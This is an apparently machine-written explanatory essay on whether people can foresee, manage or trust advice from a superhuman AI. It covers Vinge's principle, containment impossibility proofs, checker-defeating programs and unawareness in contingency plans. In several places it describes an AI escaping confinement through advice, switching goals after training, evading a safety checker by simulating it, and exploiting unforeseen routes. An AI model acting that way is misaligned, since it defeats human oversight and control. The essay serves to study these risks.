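# Can People Anticipate, Manage or Take Advice from a Superhuman AI?

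## The argument and the terms it uses

A superhuman AI system outperforms the best people, either at one kind of task or at nearly all the tasks that matter. Since about 1960, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued over what people could still do about such a system once it was running. People might try to predict its actions and prepare for them, manage it as an employer manages staff, or ask it what to do. Pessimists argue that all three approaches become unreliable once the system is far enough ahead of people, so people have to settle whatever matters before then.

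### Superhuman systems, agents and ratings

A system can be superhuman in a narrow way. AlphaGo Zero, a program that could only play the board game Go, took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any person, without studying any human games. The example comes from *The Problem*, the current public statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. A generally superhuman system, also called a superintelligence, would outdo people in nearly every domain that matters. MIRI's definition is slightly stronger and covers all human capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones".

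Being superhuman is also different from being an agent. A program that predicts the folded shape of a protein may beat every biochemist at the task, but it computes an answer and stops. An agent keeps acting on its surroundings to bring about some result, and changes course when something gets in the way. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which finds another way to win when one of its plans is blocked. Goal-directed behaviour in this sense requires no desires or emotions. Stockfish is therefore an agent, though it acts only within a chess game. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, is harder to classify because its answers still change the world through the people who act on them.

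Chess also supplies the clearest measure of a capability gap, meaning how much better one agent is than another at reaching its goals in a given domain. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, gives each player a number based on results against other rated players. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

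E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. An expected score is not quite a chance of winning, because draws count too: 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The International Chess Federation works from a printed table that departs a little from the formula. In the regulations of FIDE (2023) a gap of 400 gives 0.92, and anything above 735 rounds to a certain win.

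The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and ratings are comparable only among players from the same pool, so the rating of a program that plays only other programs can't be compared directly with a grandmaster's. Outside games, no measure is as good. There is no agreed scale on which one scientist or negotiator is 400 points better than another, so claims about a capability gap in those fields are less precise.

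An Elo gap also predicts the result of a game but not the moves. A player facing an opponent 800 points stronger can be almost sure of losing and have no idea how it will happen. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty.

### Wiener, Good and Vinge

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was among the first to set out the difficulty. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its maker put in. He cited the checkers programs of the day, which adjusted the weights they used to evaluate positions by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

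Wiener worried most about speed. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine's behaviour, but that understanding is no help if it comes after the machine has finished, just as seeing a wall is no help to a driver who sees it too late to stop. He compared the owner of such a machine to a slaveholder who wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and he supposed that many clever Greek slaves in Rome had in practice run their masters' affairs. His practical rule was that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. That is close to the conclusion of the modern argument, but Wiener reached it without assuming that the machine is cleverer than its owner.

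Wiener also noted that a player of noughts and crosses can run through every possibility and plan a defence for each. Checkers and chess are too large for that, and he thought war and business were too.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, added superior intelligence to the argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile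 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Gizmodo has remarked that writers who repeat this passage nearly always leave out the proviso and Good's opening sentence about survival. The proviso is the most important part for the question of advice. Good expected people to learn from the machine how to control it, so the machine would have to be docile before they had its instructions for keeping it that way. He also did not expect to understand what came afterwards, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. He asked who he was to guess what principles they would devise.

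The best-known version of the unpredictability claim comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He offered slight evidence for the unpredictability, reporting that novelists who tried to extrapolate technology in detail kept finding that they could not see past a point in the near future.

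Vinge gave more of an argument about confinement. He was answering Eric Drexler, the engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who believed that people could confine superhuman systems, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge separated weak superhumanity, which is a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a speeded-up dog would add up to any human insight. He thought even a weakly superhuman mind could escape confinement. He compared it to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also free them once the masters followed it. The dispute over machine advice is still largely between Drexler's position and Vinge's.

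### The premises

The argument that has grown out of this work has five premises.

1. An AI system may become far more capable than people in the domains that matter.
2. People then cannot predict the particular actions it will take.
3. Contingency plans, which list foreseen events with a response prepared for each, work only for events that somebody foresaw.
4. Managing the system takes either foresight of what it will do or the ability to judge the work it has done.
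5. The system's own advice can make up for what people lack only if they can trust the advice or check it.

The conclusion is that people cannot rely on settling, after the gap has opened, anything they failed to settle before it.

If people cannot foresee the system's actions, their list of prepared responses will have gaps, and they will not know where the gaps are. They can still manage the system wherever they are able to judge its finished work. Where they cannot, they also cannot judge the guidance it gives them, because that takes the same ability. They would have to take the guidance on trust, and that trust is justified only if it rests on something they established while they were still able to judge.

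The argument applies even to a well-disposed system, which could make a mistake in a plan that no person was able to follow. Its owners would be no better able to notice the mistake than if the system were hostile. The argument does not conclude that disaster must follow, since things may go well by luck or because somebody did the earlier work properly. Its weakest step seems to be the assumption that people who cannot check the system's work when it first surpasses them will not find a way to do so later. Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify, and people can go on judging work of that kind even when the system is far more capable than they are.

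MIRI is the most prominent holder of the view, and its statement contains every part of the argument. It says that predicting the specifics of a superintelligence's behaviour is impossible today, and that people could anticipate "a hundred different novel attack vectors" and still not have scratched the surface. Aligning an AI system means getting it to behave as its developers intend. MIRI regards reinforcement learning from human feedback as the most important technique for aligning current systems. Developers using it reward outputs of the kind that human raters score highly, and MIRI expects it to break down once the raters can no longer follow the solutions they are judging. MIRI also rejects plans to align a superintelligence using unaligned AI systems, which do not reliably pursue their developers' aims. Developers would therefore have to solve many problems "on the first critical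 try".

MIRI also goes well beyond the five premises. It expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to pursue goals its makers never intended, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. One can accept every premise above and reject that forecast, because it depends on a further claim about what goals the system would have. OpenAI, whose work MIRI wants stopped, has supported part of the argument. MIRI quotes OpenAI's July 2023 announcement that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". To address this, OpenAI set up a research team to look for new methods, but disbanded it ten months later.

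Each premise has critics. Vinge himself cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against machine minds, as critics of the premise that far more capable machines are possible. But that premise is about performance, and Stockfish wins at chess whether or not it understands anything, so their arguments are a poor objection to the premise as stated.

The claim about prediction is easier to dispute, and people disputed it early. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) comes from a two-week mailing-list debate, with Vinge taking part, about whether people could understand "posthumans". Wiener had already described a way to anticipate an opponent without working out its best move. Nelson and Napoleon, he wrote, relied on the record of what enemy commanders had done before. This method needs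 a long record and an opponent whose habits do not change, and a system that learns may provide neither. Still, it shows that predicting an opponent does not always require being as intelligent as the opponent. MIRI itself makes broad predictions, for instance that most superintelligences with the wrong goals would seek resources and control, so the premise can only be about particular actions.

A critic can answer that some contingency plans do not depend on naming the event in advance. For example, MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down frontier AI projects. But it wants the switch in place before anybody builds a superintelligence, which is what the argument would recommend. On management, people hire surgeons and lawyers whose work they could not do themselves, and this mostly works. That experience may not carry over to a superhuman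 AI, because patients rely on licensing boards, other surgeons and the courts, all made up of people about as capable as the surgeon. On advice, the standard reply is still Drexler's proposal to confine the system and examine its results, and its strength depends on what people are able to check.

### Where AI systems stood in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems outperformed people on many well-defined tasks but fell well short of them on longer, messier ones. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a small trial at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests for AI systems. Twelve junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified accounting tasks, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took under ten minutes on each. The gap might have been smaller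 with dozens of tasks and senior accountants, and Mercor has a commercial interest in such tests. In scientific programming, *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 1 December that Anthropic's later model had beaten experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks. Each task allowed up to 12 hours to improve a working program.

Models do much worse when they have to find out for themselves what the job involves. On 2 November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of long assignments in simulated workplaces across eleven fields. The best model completed 12% of the work, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law. One finance assignment gives the model a mock private equity deal with about 2,000 files to search. Mercor's accountants and models faced nothing like that, which probably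 explains much of the gap between a perfect score in accounting and a zero in finance.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in Abu Dhabi the same month that AI was now mostly smarter than the best scientists, and added that people must keep control of the future. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* pointed out that he gave no concrete evidence for the comparison. OpenAI's own estimates are more modest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October the company's agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The agents remained weak at research judgement and at planning experiments, and work that looked complete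 often contained mistakes that people had to correct.

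## Predicting the actions and predicting the outcome

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of why people cannot foresee what a more capable agent will do. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could make the same moves against Kasparov and play as well as Deep Blue. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must therefore predict some of its moves wrong. That includes its programmers, who gave up the ability to predict all its moves when they made it better at chess than they were.

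Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, and the principle is named after Vernor Vinge.

The result of a game is much easier to predict than the moves, which is why Vingean uncertainty is compatible with the principle. At a gap of 800 Elo points, the weaker player has at best about one chance in forty million of taking half the points over ten independent games, so a spectator could safely bet on the result. A spectator with an even chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves would be doing well, but would have only about one chance in a trillion of guessing forty in a row. The result is still predictable because the stronger player can win in an enormous number of different ways and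 will steer the game into one of them whatever the opponent does.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes an amateur trying to guess Kasparov's next chess move. The amateur can only pick the best move they can find, and would make the same guess for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is the better player doesn't help the amateur predict any particular move, but it does lead them to expect that Kasparov will usually beat the grandmaster.

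The principle applies only in rich domains. Noughts and crosses is not one, because a person who knows the basic strategy plays it perfectly, and even a perfect program can only draw against them. Such a person can also predict the program fairly well. They may not know which of two equally good corners it will take, but they know which moves are good and that it will choose one of them. Checkers, which Wiener counted as too large, is less clear, because a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer solved the game by computer in 2007. Whether a domain is too rich depends on who is predicting as well as on the rules.

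Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* warns that a game like noughts and crosses is a simple domain only as long as the program can do nothing except play it. In a fanciful example, the program runs on a physical computer, and if it found a way to make its transistors work as a radio, it could get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

### Randomness, opacity and unimagined options

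To a spectator, a much stronger chess player's moves can look random. Suppose the spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves at every turn, and a second machine picks its moves by lottery using those same probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each machine's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and the lottery machine to lose badly. If Deep Blue plays a move to which the spectator gave a 2% chance, the move is probably better than the spectator realised, because Deep Blue chose it to help it win, whereas the same move from the lottery machine is probably as bad as it looked.

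A reader in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, objected that coins fit the same description. Nobody can predict a single toss, yet a hundred tosses of a fair coin will nearly always give between 35 and 65 heads, and nobody thinks the coin is intelligent. The objection is right that unpredictable steps with a predictable total are not enough to show intelligence. But the forecast for a hundred tosses follows by arithmetic from the forecasts for single tosses, while the forecast that Deep Blue will win does not follow from the spectator's move probabilities. Working those probabilities through to the end of the game gives the lottery machine's results instead. Coins also do nothing to protect their total. If somebody turns over ten tails, there are ten more heads, whereas a chess program responds to interference by changing its plan.

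Opacity is a separate problem from unpredictability. A system is opaque when people cannot tell from its inner workings why it does what it does, as is usually the case with large neural networks. Deep Blue was not opaque in this sense, because its programmers had written the rules by which it searched and scored positions. They still could not predict its moves, because applying those rules took far more calculation than a person can do. A neural network trained to play perfect noughts and crosses, on the other hand, might be opaque but quite predictable. Better tools for reading neural networks could therefore help people learn what a system is aiming at while its moves remain as hard to predict as Deep Blue's.

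A chess spectator can spread probabilities over a complete list of legal moves, but nobody has such a list outside games. Cognitive uncontainability means that a person cannot imagine all of an agent's options, and so cannot put a bound on what it might do. (Arbital uses the term a little more widely and counts Deep Blue as uncontainable.) It is close to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) as unpredictability that nobody can reliably express in probabilities. Radioactive decay does not qualify, because physicists can state the odds exactly.

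An agent can be uncontainable without being more capable than people. Arbital points out that a program might search possibilities that people find hard to think about, and so surprise them while being worse at the task overall. Most anecdotes about programs doing strange things are of this kind, so they are poor evidence of superhuman ability but reasonable evidence that AI systems can surprise people well before overtaking them.

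There is also a strong form, in which people would not recognise the winning option even if they saw it. Arbital's example is somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they don't know the facts about nature that explain why it works.

People disagree about how common the strong form would be. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collects arguments on both sides in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). One argument for expecting it is that human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and new ways to exploit it have often surprised people. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, and people today have little reason to think they are the first to know all the real laws of nature.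 On the other side, some domains seem well understood. For example, even a very intelligent agent probably cannot turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. These arguments are compatible because each concerns a different domain. They suggest that people can predict the limits of what a superhuman system might do much better in chemistry than in persuasion.

### When the goal is in doubt

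People can predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting its moves because they know its programmers designed it to win. A spectator who did not know whether a very strong program was trying to win or to lose could be sure only that it would achieve whichever result it was aiming for.

The goals of modern AI systems are much less certain, because different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe a worrying case in which a model pursues the intended objective during training and switches to another once people are using it. They think this is unlikely in small models but theoretically possible in large ones. Yampolskiy adds that people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", which hardly narrows down the outcome.

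Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, suggested a way around this in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences and should be able to influence their values, and that these systems will be powerful enough to shape the world to fit those values. We could then predict the long-run future just by working out which values the creators are likely to hold. This assumes that the systems will end up with their creators' values, which nobody can yet take for granted.

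People can make some predictions about a system without knowing its goal. Yampolskiy also quotes Arbital's example of an alien machine, in which people who found superconducting cables could guess that somebody wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for. MIRI's forecast that most superintelligences would seek resources is a similar prediction, because many different goals require energy, materials and freedom from interference. The forecast doesn't cover what a superintelligence would do with those resources.

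Knowing a system's goal lets us predict only part of the outcome. A prediction that White will win a chess game leaves the final position of the pieces open, which is unimportant in chess, but such details can matter elsewhere. A system told to lower a city's electricity use could succeed by insulating houses or by driving out the inhabitants, and we could confidently predict its success without knowing which it would do. Yampolskiy makes the related argument that any desirable state of the world can be reached by infinitely many paths, most of them unsafe. He gives no way of counting the paths, so "most" is a guess, but a single harmful path is enough to cause harm if the system chooses it.

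### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy also tried to turn the Deep Blue argument into a proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its final goals.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
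3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The proof shows only that a person will get at least one of the system's decisions wrong. A beginner can still predict that Stockfish will take an undefended queen, and can predict a move with certainty when it is the only legal one. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He suggests as a rule of thumb that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence, but he does not derive this, and Arbital's weaker program that searches in strange places is a counterexample.

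Step 3 fails if the person has help from a machine. Someone with a second copy of a chess program, running with the same settings on the same hardware, can often learn the program's next move by asking the copy. They can then play as well as the program without being a great chess player. The rule in Arbital avoids this problem because it covers only prediction "without machine aid". A commenter there asked whether people could, in principle, do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. They could, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so a person who examined one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The answer would come too late to be useful, which was Wiener's worry in 1960.

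People can also know something about all of a system's actions without knowing which ones it will take. A bank that enforces a $100 limit on a card knows that every purchase will cost $100 or less without knowing what the cardholder will buy. Arbital applies the idea to an agent that designs its own successor. The agent cannot know the successor's exact actions, so it can reason about them only "inside quantifiers", meaning in statements of the form "for every action the successor takes, X is true". This is probably the most useful kind of knowledge that the proof does not rule out, because safety is a property of all of a system's actions. The proof therefore does not support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible, since an engineer might establish that every action stays within safe limits without being able to predict the next one.

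General features of the future may be predictable as well. In a reply that Yampolskiy collects, the physicist Michael Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, since people could at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Bostrom expected that a superintelligence would colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing superintelligences would behave in some of the ways that economists expect of rational agents. Unlike the limits set by physics, the colonisation forecast depends on the system having goals that lead it to expand.

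A narrower claim still holds. If a system reliably gets better results than a person could in some rich domain, then the person, working unaided and in the time available, will mispredict some of its choices, including some of those that give the system its advantage. If the person could foresee all of those, they could copy them and do as well. A high rate of correct guesses is therefore not very reassuring, because someone who foresees 38 of a program's 40 moves may have missed the two that decided the game.

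### Programs that no checker can judge

The theory of computation limits what a program could achieve if it were built to read the code of any AI system and report whether the system will do harm. Machine help gets around Vinge's principle but not this limit, which applies however capable the program's designers are, whether they are people or machines.

The limits go back to Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. If a program called Halt did, somebody could write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. G would loop forever if Halt output yes and stop if Halt output no. When G is run on its own text, it therefore loops if Halt's output is that G stops, and stops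 if Halt's output is that G loops. Halt is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) extend this result to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that always correctly determines whether running a program *R* on input *D* will harm people. They then define a program, HaltHarm, that runs any given program *T* on input *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and carries out a harmful action if that run finishes. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when *T* stops on *I*, so applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether *T* stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

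They extend this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, is as complicated as any input could be. A guarantee that the machine will never do harm would then have to cover every program, and no such guarantee is available. The Max Planck Society, which employed two of the paper's six authors, announced it to the public in blunter terms, under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

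The reduction does not require the program to be intelligent, and HaltHarm is only two lines long. Tomás Pérez-Acle, a researcher in Santiago, gives another example in a November 2026 preprint, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. His program checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not. Every line is easy to understand, but the program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since the eighteenth century. Pérez-Acle also points out that somebody who watches such a program will eventually see any forbidden action it performs, but no amount of watching can prove that it will never perform one.

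A month after the Alfonseca paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published the most direct reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has any given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. If this made superintelligence unpredictable, it would make every program unpredictable, including one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers need to know about the particular program they are working on. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method settles every mathematical statement.

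This reply is right about what the theorem shows. Yampolskiy, who is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, grants in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that a fixed program for noughts and crosses can be verified from its source code and is fully controllable. But particular cases can still be very hard. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. No general method solves this for every number of states. When they wrote, the five-state case was still unsettled. People believed that the remaining 40 or so tiny machines would run for ever, but could not prove it. An online collaboration settled the case in 2024, more than thirty years after the discovery of the five-state machine that writes the most.

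CSER also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. It argued that designers could build one that does not execute arbitrary programs, and that a sensible system would in any case run only programs that helped with its task. The Alfonseca paper anticipates this proposal, arguing that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. This disagreement is about engineering, and computability theory cannot settle it. Current AI agents routinely write and run new programs, which supports the Alfonseca assumption as a description of what people are building but does not show that they have to build systems that way.

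A checker can admit the programs it can prove safe and refuse all the others, without having to determine whether those others are unsafe. The verifier for Linux kernel extensions works this way. This approach rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many on all possible miniature programs of a certain type, using the crudest rule available, which admits a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted no unsafe programs, but it admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states and only 47.3% of those with five.

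Melo and colleagues propose building safety in from the start. No method can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is safe, but designers can begin with a few components they have proved safe and combine them in ways that preserve safety, which yields an infinite family of provably safe systems. They also recommend that every system be guaranteed to stop after a limited number of steps. Designers could then, in principle, check its behaviour on inputs of *L* bits by trying all 2^*L* of them, though this would take far too long for any realistic *L*. A faster method is to pass each answer through a judge, a program that approves the answer or replaces it with a harmless one. This makes the system safe by construction, provided the judge can detect harmful answers. Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. The difficulty is severe for a superhuman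 system, because the people who write the judge must specify what makes a plan harmful even though they may not understand the plan.

Alfonseca and colleagues make a weaker claim in their discussion than in their title. They accept approximate solutions with an arbitrarily small error rate, and they observe that nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone will not start a nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, with good reason. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which seems fair. But that doubt is based on what such a system could do and how little people would understand of it, not on the halting problem.

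### Time limits and shortcuts

Real programs run for a limited time on machines with limited memory, so the halting problem does not strictly apply to them. If a program may run for at most an hour, one can find out what it does in that hour by running it in isolation. The question is then whether a checker could get the answer faster. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in a given amount of computing time but not in significantly less.

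Pérez-Acle adapts the proof of that theorem to safety checks, using a program that resembles Turing's G. The program runs the checker on its own code, with the same time limit, then performs the forbidden action if the checker has passed it and does nothing if the checker has rejected it. Any verdict that arrives before time runs out is therefore wrong. A checker that is never wrong must run for about the whole time limit on this program, so in the worst case checking is hardly faster than running the program in isolation. Finite memory does not remove the problem, because a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* states, and the same construction can force the checker to take on the order of 2^*m* steps.

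Predicting a powerful program need not take much more computing power than the program itself uses. In his essay, which is mainly about free will, Aaronson considered the suggestion that people's choices are safe from prediction because predicting them would take as much computation as making them. He answered that this would not stop Alice from predicting Bob, because she needs only a little more computing power than he has. The theorem is nearly as strong as it could be, but it still allows a single program that simulates any program of *n*² steps in, say, *n*^2.0001 steps. It excludes only a general method that takes significantly fewer than *n*² steps.

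Particular programs may have their own shortcuts. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes a million additions, but anyone who knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can predict its answer at once. For other processes, there may be no quicker way to the result than going through the steps. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, calls such processes computationally irreducible. An irreducible process may still be predictable, as the philosophy paper *Setting the Demons Loose* argues. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy cites, found that some irreducible physical processes become predictable if one ignores the fine detail and follows only the large-scale behaviour. A chess spectator does much the same when predicting the winner and ignoring the moves.

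To estimate how often a checker would meet a program that defeats it, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random short programs and set aside those whose behaviour he could not settle. Only 1.6% of the remainder ever performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, running each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but running each for 128 steps missed none. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs are a poor guide to what a superhuman system would write, because a system trying to get past a checker would look for the rare programs that defeat it.

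To use the trick directly, the system would also need the checker's code, because Pérez-Acle's program defeats its judge by running a copy of the judge. Aaronson makes a similar point about Alice, who predicts what Bob will do. If she tells him her prediction, he can do something else, but she can seal it in an envelope and open it after he has acted. People who rely on a prediction of an AI system's behaviour would likewise have to keep that prediction from the system, which may be difficult if the system is better than they are at working out what people expect.

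AI systems are easier to predict than people in one respect. Aaronson's main doubt about predicting Bob is whether Alice could ever collect enough information about his brain without destroying it, whereas engineers can copy a program exactly and run the copy repeatedly. But the copy behaves like the original only if it receives the same inputs, and a deployed system gets its inputs from customers, markets and other machines, many of which react to what it does. For example, the owner of a trading program can run a copy tonight, but doesn't have tomorrow's prices to give it.

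## Why contingency plans fail against a more capable agent

People who cannot predict what a system will do can still draw up a contingency plan that covers several possibilities. If *E* is the set of possible events, *F* is the part of *E* that the planners have thought of, and *R* is the set of responses available to them, the plan is a function from *F* to *R*. A hospital's plan might map a power cut to starting the generators and a flood to moving patients upstairs. The plan has no response to an event in *E* but outside *F*, so the staff must improvise.

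Planners can make the list cover more cases by describing events broadly. The hospital's entry for a power cut works whether a storm or a saboteur brought down the line, so nobody has to foresee the saboteur. But a saboteur who wanted to leave the hospital without power would first drain the fuel from the generators that the plan relies on.

### Low probability and unawareness

A plan can omit an event because the planners judged it too unlikely or because nobody thought of it. A homeowner who ignores meteorites has judged them too unlikely, and could revise that judgement or buy insurance. A homeowner in 1850 could not have put even a tiny probability on radon collecting in the cellar, because radon was unknown until about 1900. Economists call this second case unawareness, which Burkhard Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

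*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) shows how people's choices would distinguish being unaware of an event from thinking it impossible. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if an event happens and another pays $100 if it doesn't. Somebody who thinks the event impossible will give nothing for the first ticket and close to $100 for the second. Somebody unaware of the event attaches no value to either. Asking people about the tickets would make them aware of the event, but a purchase can reveal unawareness indirectly. Somebody who buys a firm takes on all its liabilities, including any in fine print they never read, but the price they offer reflects only the ones they noticed.

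Schipper defines a person as unaware of an event if they don't know that it has happened and don't know that they don't know. Nobody can therefore name an event they are currently unaware of, so planners don't know where the gaps in their list of contingencies are.

Standard probability models cannot represent this because they start from a complete list of possible states of the world and assign each one a probability, even if it is zero. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper replaced the single list with a family of lists. Richer lists describe the world in a larger vocabulary, and poorer ones leave some facts out. A person may be reasoning with a poorer list that cannot describe the facts that are about to matter.

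Unawareness also changes how people play games. In an example from Halpern and Rêgo's *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), player A can end the game at once, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to player B. B then has two options. One gives A 0 and B 2, and the other is better for both players. In standard game theory, one possible outcome is that A passes and B takes the better option. But if A doesn't know that the better option exists, A expects to get 0 by passing, so A ends the game. If the unknown option had been harmful instead, A could just as easily have passed when ending the game was safer.

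A strategy in game theory is a complete contingency plan, with an action for every situation where the player might have to move. A player who is unaware of some of those situations cannot write one. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate strategy for every version of the game that the player might take to be the real one. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use an ordered set of game trees. Schipper (2023) explains in *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* that what players observe then affects both which trees they are aware of and where in a tree they think they are. More recent work, such as *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), assumes only that at each point people choose the best way to continue, as far as they can then foresee. Such replanning is sensible when there is time for it, so Wiener's worry about speed applies here too.

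Contracts are contingency plans that two parties write together. Board and Chung (2022) write in *Object-based unawareness* that the distinction between being unaware of something and not knowing it is key to the economist Jean Tirole's 2009 work on contracts that omit contingencies. The two parties may not be equally aware. Halpern and Rêgo mention disreputable companies that count on customers not realising they can complain. Unlike a flood or a storm, the better-informed party in such cases profits from the gap in the other's plan.

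People can also suspect that they have missed something, and act on that suspicion, without knowing what they missed. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual" move to the player's picture of the game, with a guess at how things would stand after it, much as a chess program stops searching at some depth and scores the position. A country that suspects its enemy has a weapon it cannot imagine may decide to seek peace, and a person who expects to learn of new options may put off a decision.

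### A thousand routes

Suppose there are 1,000 routes to some harmful outcome, and people have closed the 990 they foresaw. They don't know the other ten exist. An accident that takes one of the 1,000 routes at random has a 1% chance of taking an open one. An agent trying to cause the outcome will look for the open routes. If it has an even chance of finding each one, it fails only if it misses all ten. The chance of that is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, so it succeeds about 99.9% of the time. With *n* open routes and a chance *p* of finding each, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

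| Routes left open | Random accident | Weak searcher (*p* = 0.001) | Strong searcher (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 99.9% |
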